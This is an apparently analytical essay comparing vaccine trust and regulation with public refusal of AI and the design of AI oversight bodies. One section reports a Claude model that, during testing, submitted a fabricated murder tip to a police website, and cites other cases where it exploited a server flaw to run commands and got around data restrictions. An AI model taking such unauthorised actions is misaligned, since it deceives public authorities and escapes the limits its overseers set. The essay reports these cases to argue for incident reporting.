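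Having several authorities protects people if one of them goes wrong, but a parent who moves to another state may find that the official vaccine advice for her baby is different and have to decide whom to believe. If a national AI regulator lost public trust, states and professional bodies could take over some of its work, but a hospital might then face conflicting judgements about the same software.

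### What the recoveries share, and which cases are missing

In Denmark, Ireland, Colombia and Pakistan, recovery came after people outside the government began promoting the vaccine. Cancer charities and doctors' associations did much of the promotion in the first three countries, and religious leaders did in Pakistan. This fits the trials, in which people responded well to learning what doctors thought. Ellingson and colleagues therefore advise health authorities to build broad coalitions. They also advise responding to a scare within days, emphasising that the HPV vaccine prevents cancer, and using both traditional and social media.

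The advice is sensible, but seven cases can't show that it works. The researchers looked for countries where a scare had disrupted vaccination, and their experts wrote partly from memory about programmes they had helped to run. All seven countries later raised their uptake or restarted their programmes. Without a country that built a coalition and failed, or did nothing and recovered, we can't tell how much the coalitions contributed. Some improvement was likely anyway, since a country enters the study when its uptake is unusually low, and a scare that has already frightened nearly everyone can't spread much further.

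The study also leaves out the authorities that may have handled a scare best. Britain had a scare too, but the researchers excluded it because uptake never fell. When Panama's newspapers covered the scare in neighbouring Colombia, Panama's authorities responded quickly and worked with journalists, according to *Prevention and control of HPV infection and HPV-related cancers in Colombia*. Vaccination coverage in Panama was only 69% in 2017 because of a vaccine shortage, not fear of the vaccine.

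Brazil is a better comparison because two of its states had similar scares in the same year. In 2014, eleven girls in the state of São Paulo reported headaches, fainting and paralysed legs after HPV vaccination. Specialists promptly investigated and found a psychological cause, and all the girls recovered. The scare did not reduce vaccination there in the long run. In the remote state of Acre, dozens of girls had similar symptoms, but no official reports reached the monitoring system until 2018, and the health ministry did not commission an investigation until 2019. Coverage in Acre fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023.

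This is the study's best evidence for acting fast, but the states differ in much more than how fast they acted. São Paulo is far richer and has some of the country's best hospitals. In Acre, some local doctors alleged that the vaccine contained heavy metals, and many families rejected the psychological diagnosis, which they found stigmatising, so an earlier investigation might not have satisfied them.

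A fairer test would include every scare, even those that had little effect, and record how the authorities responded before anyone knew the outcome. It is largely too late to do this for vaccines, because nobody kept such a list and scares that were handled well are hard to find if they drew little attention. An AI oversight body could start a list now. For each publicised failure, it would record what the company and the regulator did in the first week, then track use of that system and its competitors for several years, even if press coverage ended within days.

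## How people refuse AI in practice

In May 2021 the British government announced that it would copy patients' records from general practices in England into a central database for research and planning. The database would replace names with codes, and patients could opt out. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,339,862 opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June. Opting out took more effort than answering a poll, because each patient had to find out how to object, and it meant that researchers lost the use of that patient's records.

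Developers train medical AI on records like these, though the plan itself was not an AI system. The plan is useful evidence because hardly anyone has counted refusals of AI on that scale.

### Patients who withdrew their records

An earlier scheme, care.data, had already gone wrong. In 2014 the National Health Service (NHS) in England sent a leaflet about it to 22 million homes. The NHS didn't name the scheme in the leaflet or include an opt-out form, and it told anyone who was unhappy to speak to their GP practice. According to The Register's *One million patients have opted out of Care.data* (2016), the main controversy was that nobody had consulted patients about sharing their data with private companies.

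Digital Health's *Delay to 700,000 patient opt-outs* (2015) reports that the agency in charge had yet to act on 700,000 objections more than a year after patients made them, because it lacked the staff and systems. The agency also feared that acting on them would stop patients being called for health screening. According to Pulse, it began to honour the objections only when the health secretary ordered it to, from 29 April 2016. The government abandoned care.data that summer.

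| Date | Patients in England who had opted out |
|---|---|
| April 2016, after care.data | 2.2% (about 1.23 million) |
| End of May 2021 | 2.8% (1.68 million) |
| End of June 2021, after the GP data plan | 5.0% (3.02 million) |
| October 2023 | 5.4% (just over 3.3 million) |

The share of patients who had opted out rose by about half a percentage point in the five years after care.data, then by more than two points in a month. HSCIC's *Care Information Choices* (2016), the official count, gives the 2016 percentage, and Pinsent Masons' *Opt out statistics highlight need for better engagement with the public* gives the number of patients. The 2023 figures come from Hutchings's *Questions of trust?* (2023).

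The opt-out rate has not come down since. Vaccine uptake can recover after a scare because each year's parents make a new decision, but an opt-out stays in force until the patient cancels it. A scandal can therefore reduce the available data for decades, even if most of the people who opted out have forgotten why.

People in their thirties were the most likely to have opted out by June 2021 (6.4%), and women opted out more often than men. The evidence on income is less clear. Tazare and colleagues found no consistent link between opt-outs and how poor an area was, while Hutchings reports that the rate in 2023 was about a third higher in the best-off areas than in the poorest. Tazare and colleagues measured poverty by the location of the GP practice, which may have hidden differences between its patients. If the poorest areas do have fewer opt-outs, people there may be more content or may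 not know that they can object.

Each patient who opts out of sharing health records does a little harm to other people, so opting out is one of the few cases in which collective responsibility clearly applies to refusing a computer system. Tazare and colleagues describe an imaginary study of a rare cancer that uses the records of 10 million adults. With all the records, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. If 5% of patients opt out at random, the chance falls only to 78%, and if 20% do, it falls to 71%. Opt-outs do more damage when they aren't random. If people with anxiety and people with the cancer were both especially likely to opt out, the remaining records could show a false link between the two conditions.

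### Objecting to the supplier

The current dispute in England is about the Federated Data Platform, which links patient and hospital data across the NHS and runs on software from Palantir, an American data company. Mathieson (2026), in *NHS patients can't opt out of Palantir's data platform*, reports that patients can stop the NHS using their data for research and planning, but can't keep it off the platform altogether.

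Some patients have opted out of research anyway. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* describes a letter from August 2026 in which the minister, James Frith, reported about 60,000 extra opt-outs in four months. He attributed them to media interest and worried that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to share data with the NHS. The increase is about 0.1% of the population. Frith compared it with 2021, when he said the opt-out rate had started below 1%, although the NHS data that Tazare and colleagues used put it at 2.8%. Any patients who opted out to protest against Palantir withheld their records from medical researchers, but the platform kept those records for the patients' own care.

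Others objected more directly. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the end of September, more than 44,000 people had filed objections under data protection law through the campaign group 38 Degrees. The health charity MedAct says that more than 85,000 patients have complained to their hospitals, though some people may have done both. The campaigners object to Palantir because Israel's armed forces and the American immigration authorities also use its technology. The company replies that hospitals using its software have carried out 117,000 additional operations. Even if the software made all of those operations possible, that doesn't answer an objection to the company's other customers.

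In November the UK government decided to keep Palantir's NHS contract until 2029 instead of ending it early. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search for a new contractor will begin in the second half of 2027 and that Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

### Saying no in clinics and schools

Patients seem more likely to refuse an AI note-taker when they are told more about it before deciding. In the survey of 103 patients by Lawrence and colleagues, 82% agreed to the software after reading a brief description, but only 55% agreed after reading about its AI features, where it stored data and which companies were involved. A clinic that explains little may therefore record few refusals.

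Doctors also choose whom to ask. Some told Lawrence and colleagues that they relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients wouldn't like the note-taking software. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation and interview study, also found that doctors sometimes didn't mention the software at all, so some likely refusals go uncounted. It found too that some patients agree at first and then ask the doctor to turn the software off partway through the visit, which a record of consent at the start would miss.

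In schools, parents often have no way to refuse. New Mexico uses an AI program called Amira to test children's reading. Education Week (2026) quotes a mother in Albuquerque who wants the tests to continue because they can reveal learning difficulties, but doesn't want an AI tool to give the tests. She hoped the district would create an opt-out. The Star's *Some parents don't want their kids to use tech at school* (2026) reports that in a Philadelphia suburb, over 600 people signed a petition to keep parents' right to opt their children out of digital devices at school, and the district resisted. That dispute was about screens in general, not only AI.

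Parents who can't opt their own child out of AI have to seek a change for every child. *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (Baires, 2026) reports that parents in Bend, Oregon, protested against a chatbot named Raina because they feared children would become attached to it, and the company behind it removed it from all its products for students. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the two largest American school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had imposed sweeping bans on AI. New York's ban lasts one school year and covers children up to eighth grade (about age 13). Another report in Education Week (2026) describes the limited trials that the city will allow in high schools and the objection that richer children will learn to use AI at home while poorer ones won't learn at all.

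The bans don't mean that parents reject AI outright. The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reports that 75% of parents support a pause. But Rubin's *Survey* describes a National Parents Union poll in which 77% want schools to teach children to use AI tools effectively. If both polls are accurate, at least 52% of parents hold both views. These parents may want schools to wait until somebody has worked out how to use AI well.

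In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap compares the backlash to vaccine refusal, noting that the United States has had more measles cases this year than in any year since 1991. He argues that families who refuse the reading test could deprive children of early help, just as families who refused the measles vaccine exposed children to the disease. The comparison would be fair if the evidence for the program were as strong as the evidence for the vaccine. Even then, the mother in Albuquerque would resemble a parent who wants her child protected from measles but prefers a different vaccine.

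### Told to use AI at work

Pressure from employers seems to increase AI use. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that in Danish occupations where chatbots are useful, 83% of workers used them if their employer encouraged it, compared with 47% otherwise. Some of that gap may exist because employers encourage chatbots where they help most. Some employers go further than encouragement. In 2025 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said he had dismissed engineers who had no good reason for missing his deadline to sign up for AI coding tools.

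An organisation can sign up for a tool that its staff don't use, and the NHS dispute over the Palantir platform shows how hard it can be to tell whether they are using it. The BMJ's *Palantir* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a coalition of unions, patient groups and human rights organisations urged every hospital in England to disobey an NHS instruction to adopt the platform. By June, 170 of just over 200 hospital trusts had signed up. But the MP who chairs Parliament's health committee said that clinicians were choosing not to use the platform even where their trust had it. *Doctors not using Palantir platform despite signing up, says HSCC chair* (Lowden, 2026) reports that the minister called this "not factual", because 139 trusts were already live.

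Both figures could be right, since a platform can be live in a hospital where half the doctors avoid it. Neither shows how many clinicians log in. In *AI adoption in health care stalls on trust, not resistance* (2026), the doctor Harvey Castro writes that clinicians "rarely refuse a new tool out loud." That is one doctor's opinion, but it is plausible, because a nurse is much less likely to get into trouble for quietly ignoring a program than for announcing that she won't use it. An employer can check compliance with a vaccine mandate by asking for a certificate, but log-in records don't show whether anybody paid attention to the AI's suggestions.

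Unions can refuse openly at less risk to each member. About 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and pay and AI were among the main issues. Under the contract they won, studios can't require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees.

### Fighting data centres

The largest organised refusals target data centres. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first American state to pause the construction of large ones. The governor's order stops state environmental permits for a year for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, 2026). The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill, by votes of 44 to 16 and 102 to 39 (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026), which would apply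 from 20 megawatts (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026).

The pause had little effect at first because New York had almost no data centers, according to Izaguirre (2026), *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. But developers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of grid power for new ones, so the pause does block real projects. The order was meant to give the state time to write rules protecting the environment and the electricity grid. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* lists the bill's aims as environmental assessments, separate electricity and water rates, and protections for workers. Most of these concerns would also apply to data centers that don't run AI.

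Polls also suggest that opposition to data centres is partly separate from distrust of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that the share of Americans opposed to a local data centre rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was 39% at the start of that period and didn't change significantly, so growing dislike of AI can't explain much of the rise in opposition. According to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, half of the people who told Gallup they were concerned about a local data centre mentioned the drain on resources.

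Attitudes to AI still help to explain who objects. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 32% of voters favoured data centres in their area, compared with 54% of those who used AI every week. Some of the difference may be due to age and sex, since men and younger voters were also less opposed.

Many people oppose data centres even when they wouldn't live near one. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans in the October ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and that even more opposed them in their own community. Noise wouldn't explain opposition to a data centre several states away. Some people may expect higher electricity bills wherever it is built, and others may want to slow AI down.

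The figures depend on the question asked. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which only 41% of respondents opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. Opposition has grown in the polls and in legislatures, where members across the country have filed more than 300 bills on data centres.

Consumer boycotts of AI are much harder to measure. An organiser can count how many people promise to cancel a chatbot subscription, but not how many do cancel or how many then switch to a rival chatbot.

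### Revolts against automated decisions

In three government scandals, people had no chance to refuse a system before it harmed them. Each system made important decisions about people who hadn't chosen to use it, and the revolt came after those decisions.

In 2020 England cancelled its A-levels, the school-leaving exams, because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict grades and to rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes, a statistical model then calculated how many of each grade the school should get, based largely on the school's results in earlier years, and assigned them in order of rank. A brilliant pupil could miss the top grade because nobody at her school had recently earned it. The model set about 39% of grades lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, some swearing at "the algorithm". Within four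 days of the results, the government let pupils have their teachers' predicted grades wherever those were higher.

Pupils mainly objected to the rule used to set their grades in 2020, despite their chants against the algorithm. Ofqual also uses statistics to set grade boundaries in ordinary years without provoking street protests, but in those years a pupil's grade depends on her own exam paper. A civil servant could have applied the 2020 rule by hand and caused the same anger. Pupils also had an interest in getting higher grades, so their protest doesn't prove that they had studied the model and found it unfair.

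Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. From 2016 the government compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their tax records, and often spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The calculation assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, so it produced a debt she didn't owe. She then had to prove the government wrong, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

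The government claimed about A$1.7 billion in this way from more than 430,000 people. Many paid, and the government later had to refund over A$700 million. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Correctly working software would have produced the same debts. Campaigners and lawyers attacked the averaging rule and the demand that people disprove their own debts, and they blamed the ministers and officials who had ignored warnings for years.

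Of these cases, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal most resembles current worries about AI. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a small mistake such as a missing signature. It used a self-learning model to select applications for officials to check, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The software helped determine who came under suspicion, but the harsh repayment rule came from the law and how officials and courts applied it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

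The Dutch were angry mainly at the state, which had called innocent parents fraudsters and then resisted their efforts to clear their names. Replacing the model would not have ended that anger. Yet the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later, so even a scandal of this size does not necessarily change how most people vote.

After the Dengvaxia scare, parents in the Philippines could refuse the next vaccine, but Australians on benefits couldn't decline the next debt notice and could only complain, sue or campaign. Serious distrust can therefore go unnoticed when few individuals refuse, until a court case or an election gives people a way to express it.

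### Why people use what they oppose

A bookkeeper who fears that AI will destroy jobs wouldn't save any by giving up her chatbot, and she would lose an hour a day that her competitors still save. Voting against a data centre takes her little effort and might stop it from being built. She can keep using the chatbot and vote against the data centre without contradicting herself, which is one reason chatbot use has grown while opinions of AI have worsened.

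A parent can refuse a vaccine for her own child without anyone else's agreement, but a household can't opt out of higher electricity prices or a weaker job market caused by AI. Opposition becomes local because a council or state can refuse a building permit for a data center, while residents have no power over how a chatbot is designed. Vaccination became political in Victorian England for a similar reason, after the law took away the household's choice.

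If this explanation is right, AI refusal should look more like vaccine refusal when the risk falls on the person refusing and refusing is easy. The 2021 opt-outs fit this pattern because patients could protect their own records. The mother in Albuquerque would fit it too if her district gave her an opt-out form. Offering individual opt-outs might therefore ease pressure on schools to ban AI for everyone, though no district seems to have tested this.

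Recorded objections to AI are a poor test of the prediction that reasons for refusing it spread across the five Cs. Most of them concern who holds the data, the company involved, harm to the community, or the lack of a choice. The people who file legal objections or attend council meetings are the ones who care most, so the record leaves out people who have no interest in chatbots or can't work out how to use one. Pew's survey of non-users is better evidence, and it found a wider range of reasons.

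The prediction about compulsion has better support, but only for the part that compulsion gets people to comply. Pressure is associated with higher use in Danish workplaces, most English hospital trusts signed up to a platform that a coalition asked them to refuse, and many Australians paid debts they didn't owe. It is much less clear that compulsion makes people more resistant afterwards. The writers' strike and the claims about NHS clinicians are consistent with this, but nobody measured whether the same people became less willing to accept the next AI tool, as Betsch and Böhm did with a second vaccine.

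The new NHS contract could show what people are refusing if another company wins it and runs much the same software. Complaints and new opt-outs should then fall sharply if patients mainly objected to Palantir. If complaints and opt-outs continue, patients objected to the platform itself or to the NHS sharing the data at all.

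## What makes an AI oversight body legitimate to the public

Most people couldn't name the AI systems that affect them, let alone test one. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that the public therefore depends on expert auditors with the power to punish rule-breakers, and that people distrust AI largely because they can see how little auditing and enforcement exists.

### Why the public needs somebody else to check

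Research on trust in AI is usually about users deciding whether to adopt a product. But a bank or a benefits office often applies AI to people who never chose it. Their distrust doesn't reduce sales for the company that sells the AI, so it doesn't push the company to improve.

These people also can't judge the systems themselves, because they lack the expertise, often don't know AI is involved, and would have too many systems to assess. A woman who learned to evaluate the program that sorted her job application would have to start again with the one that set her insurance premium.

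Knowles and Richards conclude that people form a view of AI as a whole, much as they do of banking or medicine. People trust or distrust the rules and those who enforce them, rather than any one product or company. In the same way, someone who lets an unfamiliar surgeon operate relies on a system that trains surgeons and can strike them off. If a harmful AI system stays in use, the public sees a failure of the whole regulatory system.

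Companies should document their systems in a standard form, and independent auditors should examine the documents and penalise failures. The auditors' decisions should build up into something like case law. The public doesn't need to read any of it, but does need to know that someone competent reads it and can act on it. Knowles and Richards suggest that explaining to the public how an AI works could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to check the system themselves.

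The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own. Its starting point is also dated, because about half of American adults now use chatbots, mostly by choice, and can judge many of the answers. Its argument applies best to systems that make decisions about people. Its warning about explanations looks too strong, because in experiments, a simple diagram made people more willing to use a skin cancer algorithm.

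It is also uncertain how people react when they see a regulator punish somebody. If it bans a harmful AI program, some will conclude that the regulator works and others that AI is dangerous. When Japan's government stopped recommending the HPV vaccine, many parents there seem to have concluded that the vaccine was dangerous.

### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers would object that nobody can trust an AI, because trust involves counting on someone's goodwill. If a shelf collapses, the man who relied on it to hold his books is annoyed but not betrayed. On this view, if an AI system has no goodwill, people can only rely on it, and survey questions about "trust in AI" are confused.

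Knowles and Richards reply that people can trust the inspectors and lawmakers behind the machine, who are capable of goodwill and betrayal, without needing to trust the machine itself. An air passenger, for example, relies on the plane but trusts the people who certify and maintain it.

*Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) objects on more practical grounds that asking patients to trust the companies bringing AI into healthcare asks them to put themselves at those companies' mercy, with little evidence of goodwill. It argues instead for enforceable laws that make companies predictable by attaching heavy penalties to misconduct. Companies might then earn patients' trust. The paper cites the abandoned English scheme care.data as an example of officials trying to win people over to a decision already made for them.

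Both papers argue for enforceable rules, but they disagree about the goal. Knowles and Richards think trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy. That works only if the public can distinguish effective inspection from effective advertising, and the experiments on labels suggest that it often can't. I think it is safer to put enforcement first, as Kerasidou and colleagues do. But their approach still requires trust, because the public can't check the enforcers either.

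Vaccine regulators have spent decades trying to earn public acceptance, and four of their practices could transfer to AI: testing before release, public reporting of suspected harm, compensation without proof of fault, and separating the people who promote a product from those who regulate it. Each might give an oversight body a better claim to authority (justified legitimacy), make the public more willing to accept that authority (perceived legitimacy), or both.

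### Testing before release

A vaccine maker usually tests a new product on dozens of volunteers, then hundreds, then thousands or tens of thousands, with a comparison group that doesn't get it. The regulator examines the results and the factory. The company can't sell the vaccine without approval, so poor test results can keep it off the market.

Trials still miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes a share *p* of people, the chance that *n* vaccinated volunteers all escape it is

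(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a vaccine injures each recipient with probability *p*, the chance that a trial of *n* vaccinated people has no injuries is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people is injured, the trial therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a risk above 1 in 5,000. It could easily miss a risk of 1 in 10,000, which would injure 100 of every million children vaccinated. An AI developer has the same problem, because millions of users will try things that its testers never thought of.

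Official approval seems to reassure people, at least in the hypothetical clinic visits that Bracic and colleagues described. Evidence from real decisions is less encouraging. In 2021, about three in ten unvaccinated Americans told pollsters they would be more likely to get a COVID-19 vaccine if it had full approval rather than emergency authorisation. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine that August, but daily first doses were falling again within weeks. Some of the people who told pollsters that approval mattered may have wanted a respectable reason for waiting.

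### Reports of suspected harm

The CDC and the FDA have run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) since 1990 to find harms that trials miss. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination without showing that the vaccine caused it, and health workers must report certain problems. Officials look for unusual patterns in the reports. They can then use medical records to compare how often a suspected problem occurs with and without the vaccine.

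In 1999, VAERS helped reveal a danger in RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July it had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated babies. The CDC advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the maker withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. New rotavirus vaccines arrived from 2006 and most American babies now get one, so a public withdrawal doesn't have to turn parents against later vaccines.

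People often misread the raw reports as a count of injuries. Suppose that a country vaccinates 10 million people over 65, and that 4% of people that age die in a typical year. Even if the vaccine is harmless, about

10,000,000 × 0.04 ÷ 52 ≈ 7,700

of them will die within a week of their injection. During the pandemic, American health workers had to report deaths after COVID-19 vaccination whatever the cause, and opponents of the vaccines presented the total as a death toll. VAERS will accept almost anything at first. One doctor, to make this point, reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk.

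Publishing reports of suspected vaccine harms may reduce trust. Laura Scherer and her colleagues found in 2016 that people who read detailed reports about the HPV vaccine from VAERS, the US system for collecting such reports, became less willing to accept the vaccine, although most of them thought it had caused few or none of the deaths described. That is a reason to publish the reports with the expected number of events and the results of any investigation. Hiding them would be worse, because researchers outside the government could no longer look for patterns that officials had missed.

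A public database of AI failures would have the same weakness. Ten complaints about a program used in three hospitals might be far more serious than a thousand about a chatbot with a billion users. To make the counts comparable, developers would have to publish how much people use each system. Victims would also need to know that AI was involved before they could report it, whereas parents know when their child has had an injection.

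### Compensation without proof of fault

In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by setting up a compensation programme, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. An injured person claims against the government and doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

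A claim still depends on whether the vaccine caused the injury. The programme keeps a table of recognised injuries and the period in which each should appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. For an injury not in the table, the claimant must provide evidence that the vaccine was the cause.

The main argument for compensation is fairness. A society that urges parents to vaccinate for everyone's benefit should look after the few children who are harmed. There is very little evidence that compensation increases trust. The programme was created to keep manufacturers in business, and many parents have probably never heard of it. Opponents cite its payments as proof that vaccines are dangerous, although in about 60% of compensated cases the government settled without concluding that the vaccine had caused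 the injury.

Patients injured by medical AI may struggle to prove who was at fault. Kerasidou and colleagues cite legal research suggesting that English law tends to protect technology companies and hold clinicians responsible for defects in the software they use. A no-fault fund would compensate patients without requiring them to prove whether the company or the clinician made the mistake.

But the fund would need its own table of injuries, and AI causes too many kinds of harm for one table. The fund could start with a single product, such as software that reads breast scans. If the software cleared a scan on which independent specialists could see a tumour, the patient would be paid without having to explain how the software works. A flat tax would charge careful and careless companies the same, so companies with worse records should pay more.

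### Keeping promoters apart from police

An agency that promotes a technology has a reason to overlook its faults. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. In 1972, the US government moved vaccine regulation from the National Institutes of Health, a research agency, to the FDA. The CDC still both recommended vaccines and monitored their safety, but in 2005 it moved its safety office out of the immunisation programme.

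Nobody seems to have measured whether these changes increased public trust. The OECD's surveys link trust in government to perceived integrity, so an effect is plausible, but few people could say which office monitors vaccine safety.

Separate offices offer little protection if they answer to the same politician. The FDA and the CDC both report to the health secretary, and the recent changes at American health agencies came from that level. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the health department has begun an initiative to expand research into possible vaccine injuries, and that some medical organisations question how people will perceive it. The same research might have reassured parents under another secretary.

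### What the existing AI bodies can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Companies give it access by agreement, and it has no licensing power like the FDA's. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business, and CAISI's duties include resisting foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

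Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies agree to share, but it can't forbid a release. The government gave its predecessor £100 million in 2023. The institute is part of the ministry for science and technology, which also wants Britain to attract AI companies.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. From August 2026, the Commission can demand information about these models, evaluate them, and restrict or withdraw them from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model, and the office must also support Europe's AI industry.

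The newest arrangement relies on private auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they agreed to in December. By the end of that month, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has tested anything.

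| Body | Testing before release | Reports of harm | Compensation | Promotion kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | If the company agrees | No equivalent of VAERS | None | No |
| AI Security Institute | If the company agrees | No equivalent of VAERS | None | No |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access, but approval isn't required | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it | None of its own | No |
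| Auditors under the accord | Depends on the contract | Not among the dated pledges | None | The company hires its own auditor |

None of these bodies compensates people harmed by AI. However, EU countries must apply new product liability rules to software, including AI, that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they won't help someone whom an AI has wrongly refused a loan.

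Auditors who depend on their clients for work have a reason to be lenient, but there is good evidence that changing how they are hired, paid and checked can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and fellow economists had auditors randomly assigned to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. The White House could ask the six companies to pay into a similar fund. AI audits would be harder to recheck than pollution readings, though, because experts don't yet agree on how to measure many of the risks.

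### A false tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, submitted a made-up witness account of a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives.

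According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, while reviewing old test records, and ended the testing process that day. It told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic said it had informed them as soon as its technical review was complete.

The police heard after 81 days, and for the first 72 of them Anthropic didn't know either. Even a strict reporting deadline, counted from the day of discovery, could have saved at most nine days. The 15 days that American rules give vaccine makers to report serious unexpected reactions would have made no difference. To report promptly, Anthropic would have had to notice the tip in July. For example, software could have flagged every form its models sent to a real website, and a person could have checked the flagged forms the next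 morning.

Anthropic would also have needed a rule that covered the case. It had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or "submit anything destructive", but hadn't banned all form submissions. Reporting laws have similar gaps. The EU's definition of a serious incident centres on outcomes such as death, damage to health or property, and disruption of essential services, and a tip that ends up in a spam folder is none of these. VAERS avoids this problem by accepting reports of suspected harm, however minor. An AI rule could likewise cover any false statement a model sends to a public authority, even if nobody acts on it.

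The police could not have filed the report themselves, because the form's name and contact fields were blank and nothing showed that a machine had filled it in. Developers therefore have to report such cases to the organisation affected, which can delete the false record, and to an oversight body, which can check whether other companies' models do the same.

Anthropic found and published the incident itself. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes other cases in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server or got around restrictions on data. The company says the real-world impact was minimal, and that it notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons to keep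 the names from the public, but outsiders then have to take the company's word for how serious the cases were. A regulator could see the names and check the account.

According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems. A company that looks for such incidents and reports them will get worse headlines than one that never looks. Honest companies lose less by reporting if every company has to report and regulators inspect test records.

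### Reassurance without power

A weak oversight body can do harm if people take its existence as proof of safety. Suppose that a share *g* of AI systems are safe, and that an auditor passes every safe system but also passes a share *f* of the unsafe ones. The chance that a system with a certificate is safe is then

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*).

If 80% of AI systems are safe, and an auditor passes all of those but only one in ten unsafe systems, a certified system has about a 98% chance of being safe. If the auditor passes nine in ten unsafe systems, the chance is only 82%. Patients see the same certificate in both cases. Those reassured by the weaker auditor's certificate are worse off than if it had never been issued, because they might otherwise have asked for a human doctor.

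The six companies' auditors could be either kind, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how often the auditors fail a system and what happens next. An oversight body should publish how many systems it has examined, how many it has objected to, and how many companies went ahead anyway. If many companies went ahead, the public will learn that the body lacks power, which is useful to know even if it embarrasses the body.

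Governments may still have good reason to keep institutes that have no power to stop a release. Their staff are learning how to test advanced models, and a future regulator will need people who can. A company may also fix a dangerous fault when an institute points it out privately. The danger comes from presenting this work as if it were approval.

### When authority depends on the party in office

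The White House task force behind the accord is close to the president. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it formally adopted its charter only in October 2026. Confidence in AI regulation already shifted from one party's supporters to the other's when the presidency changed parties, so confidence in the task force may well do the same.

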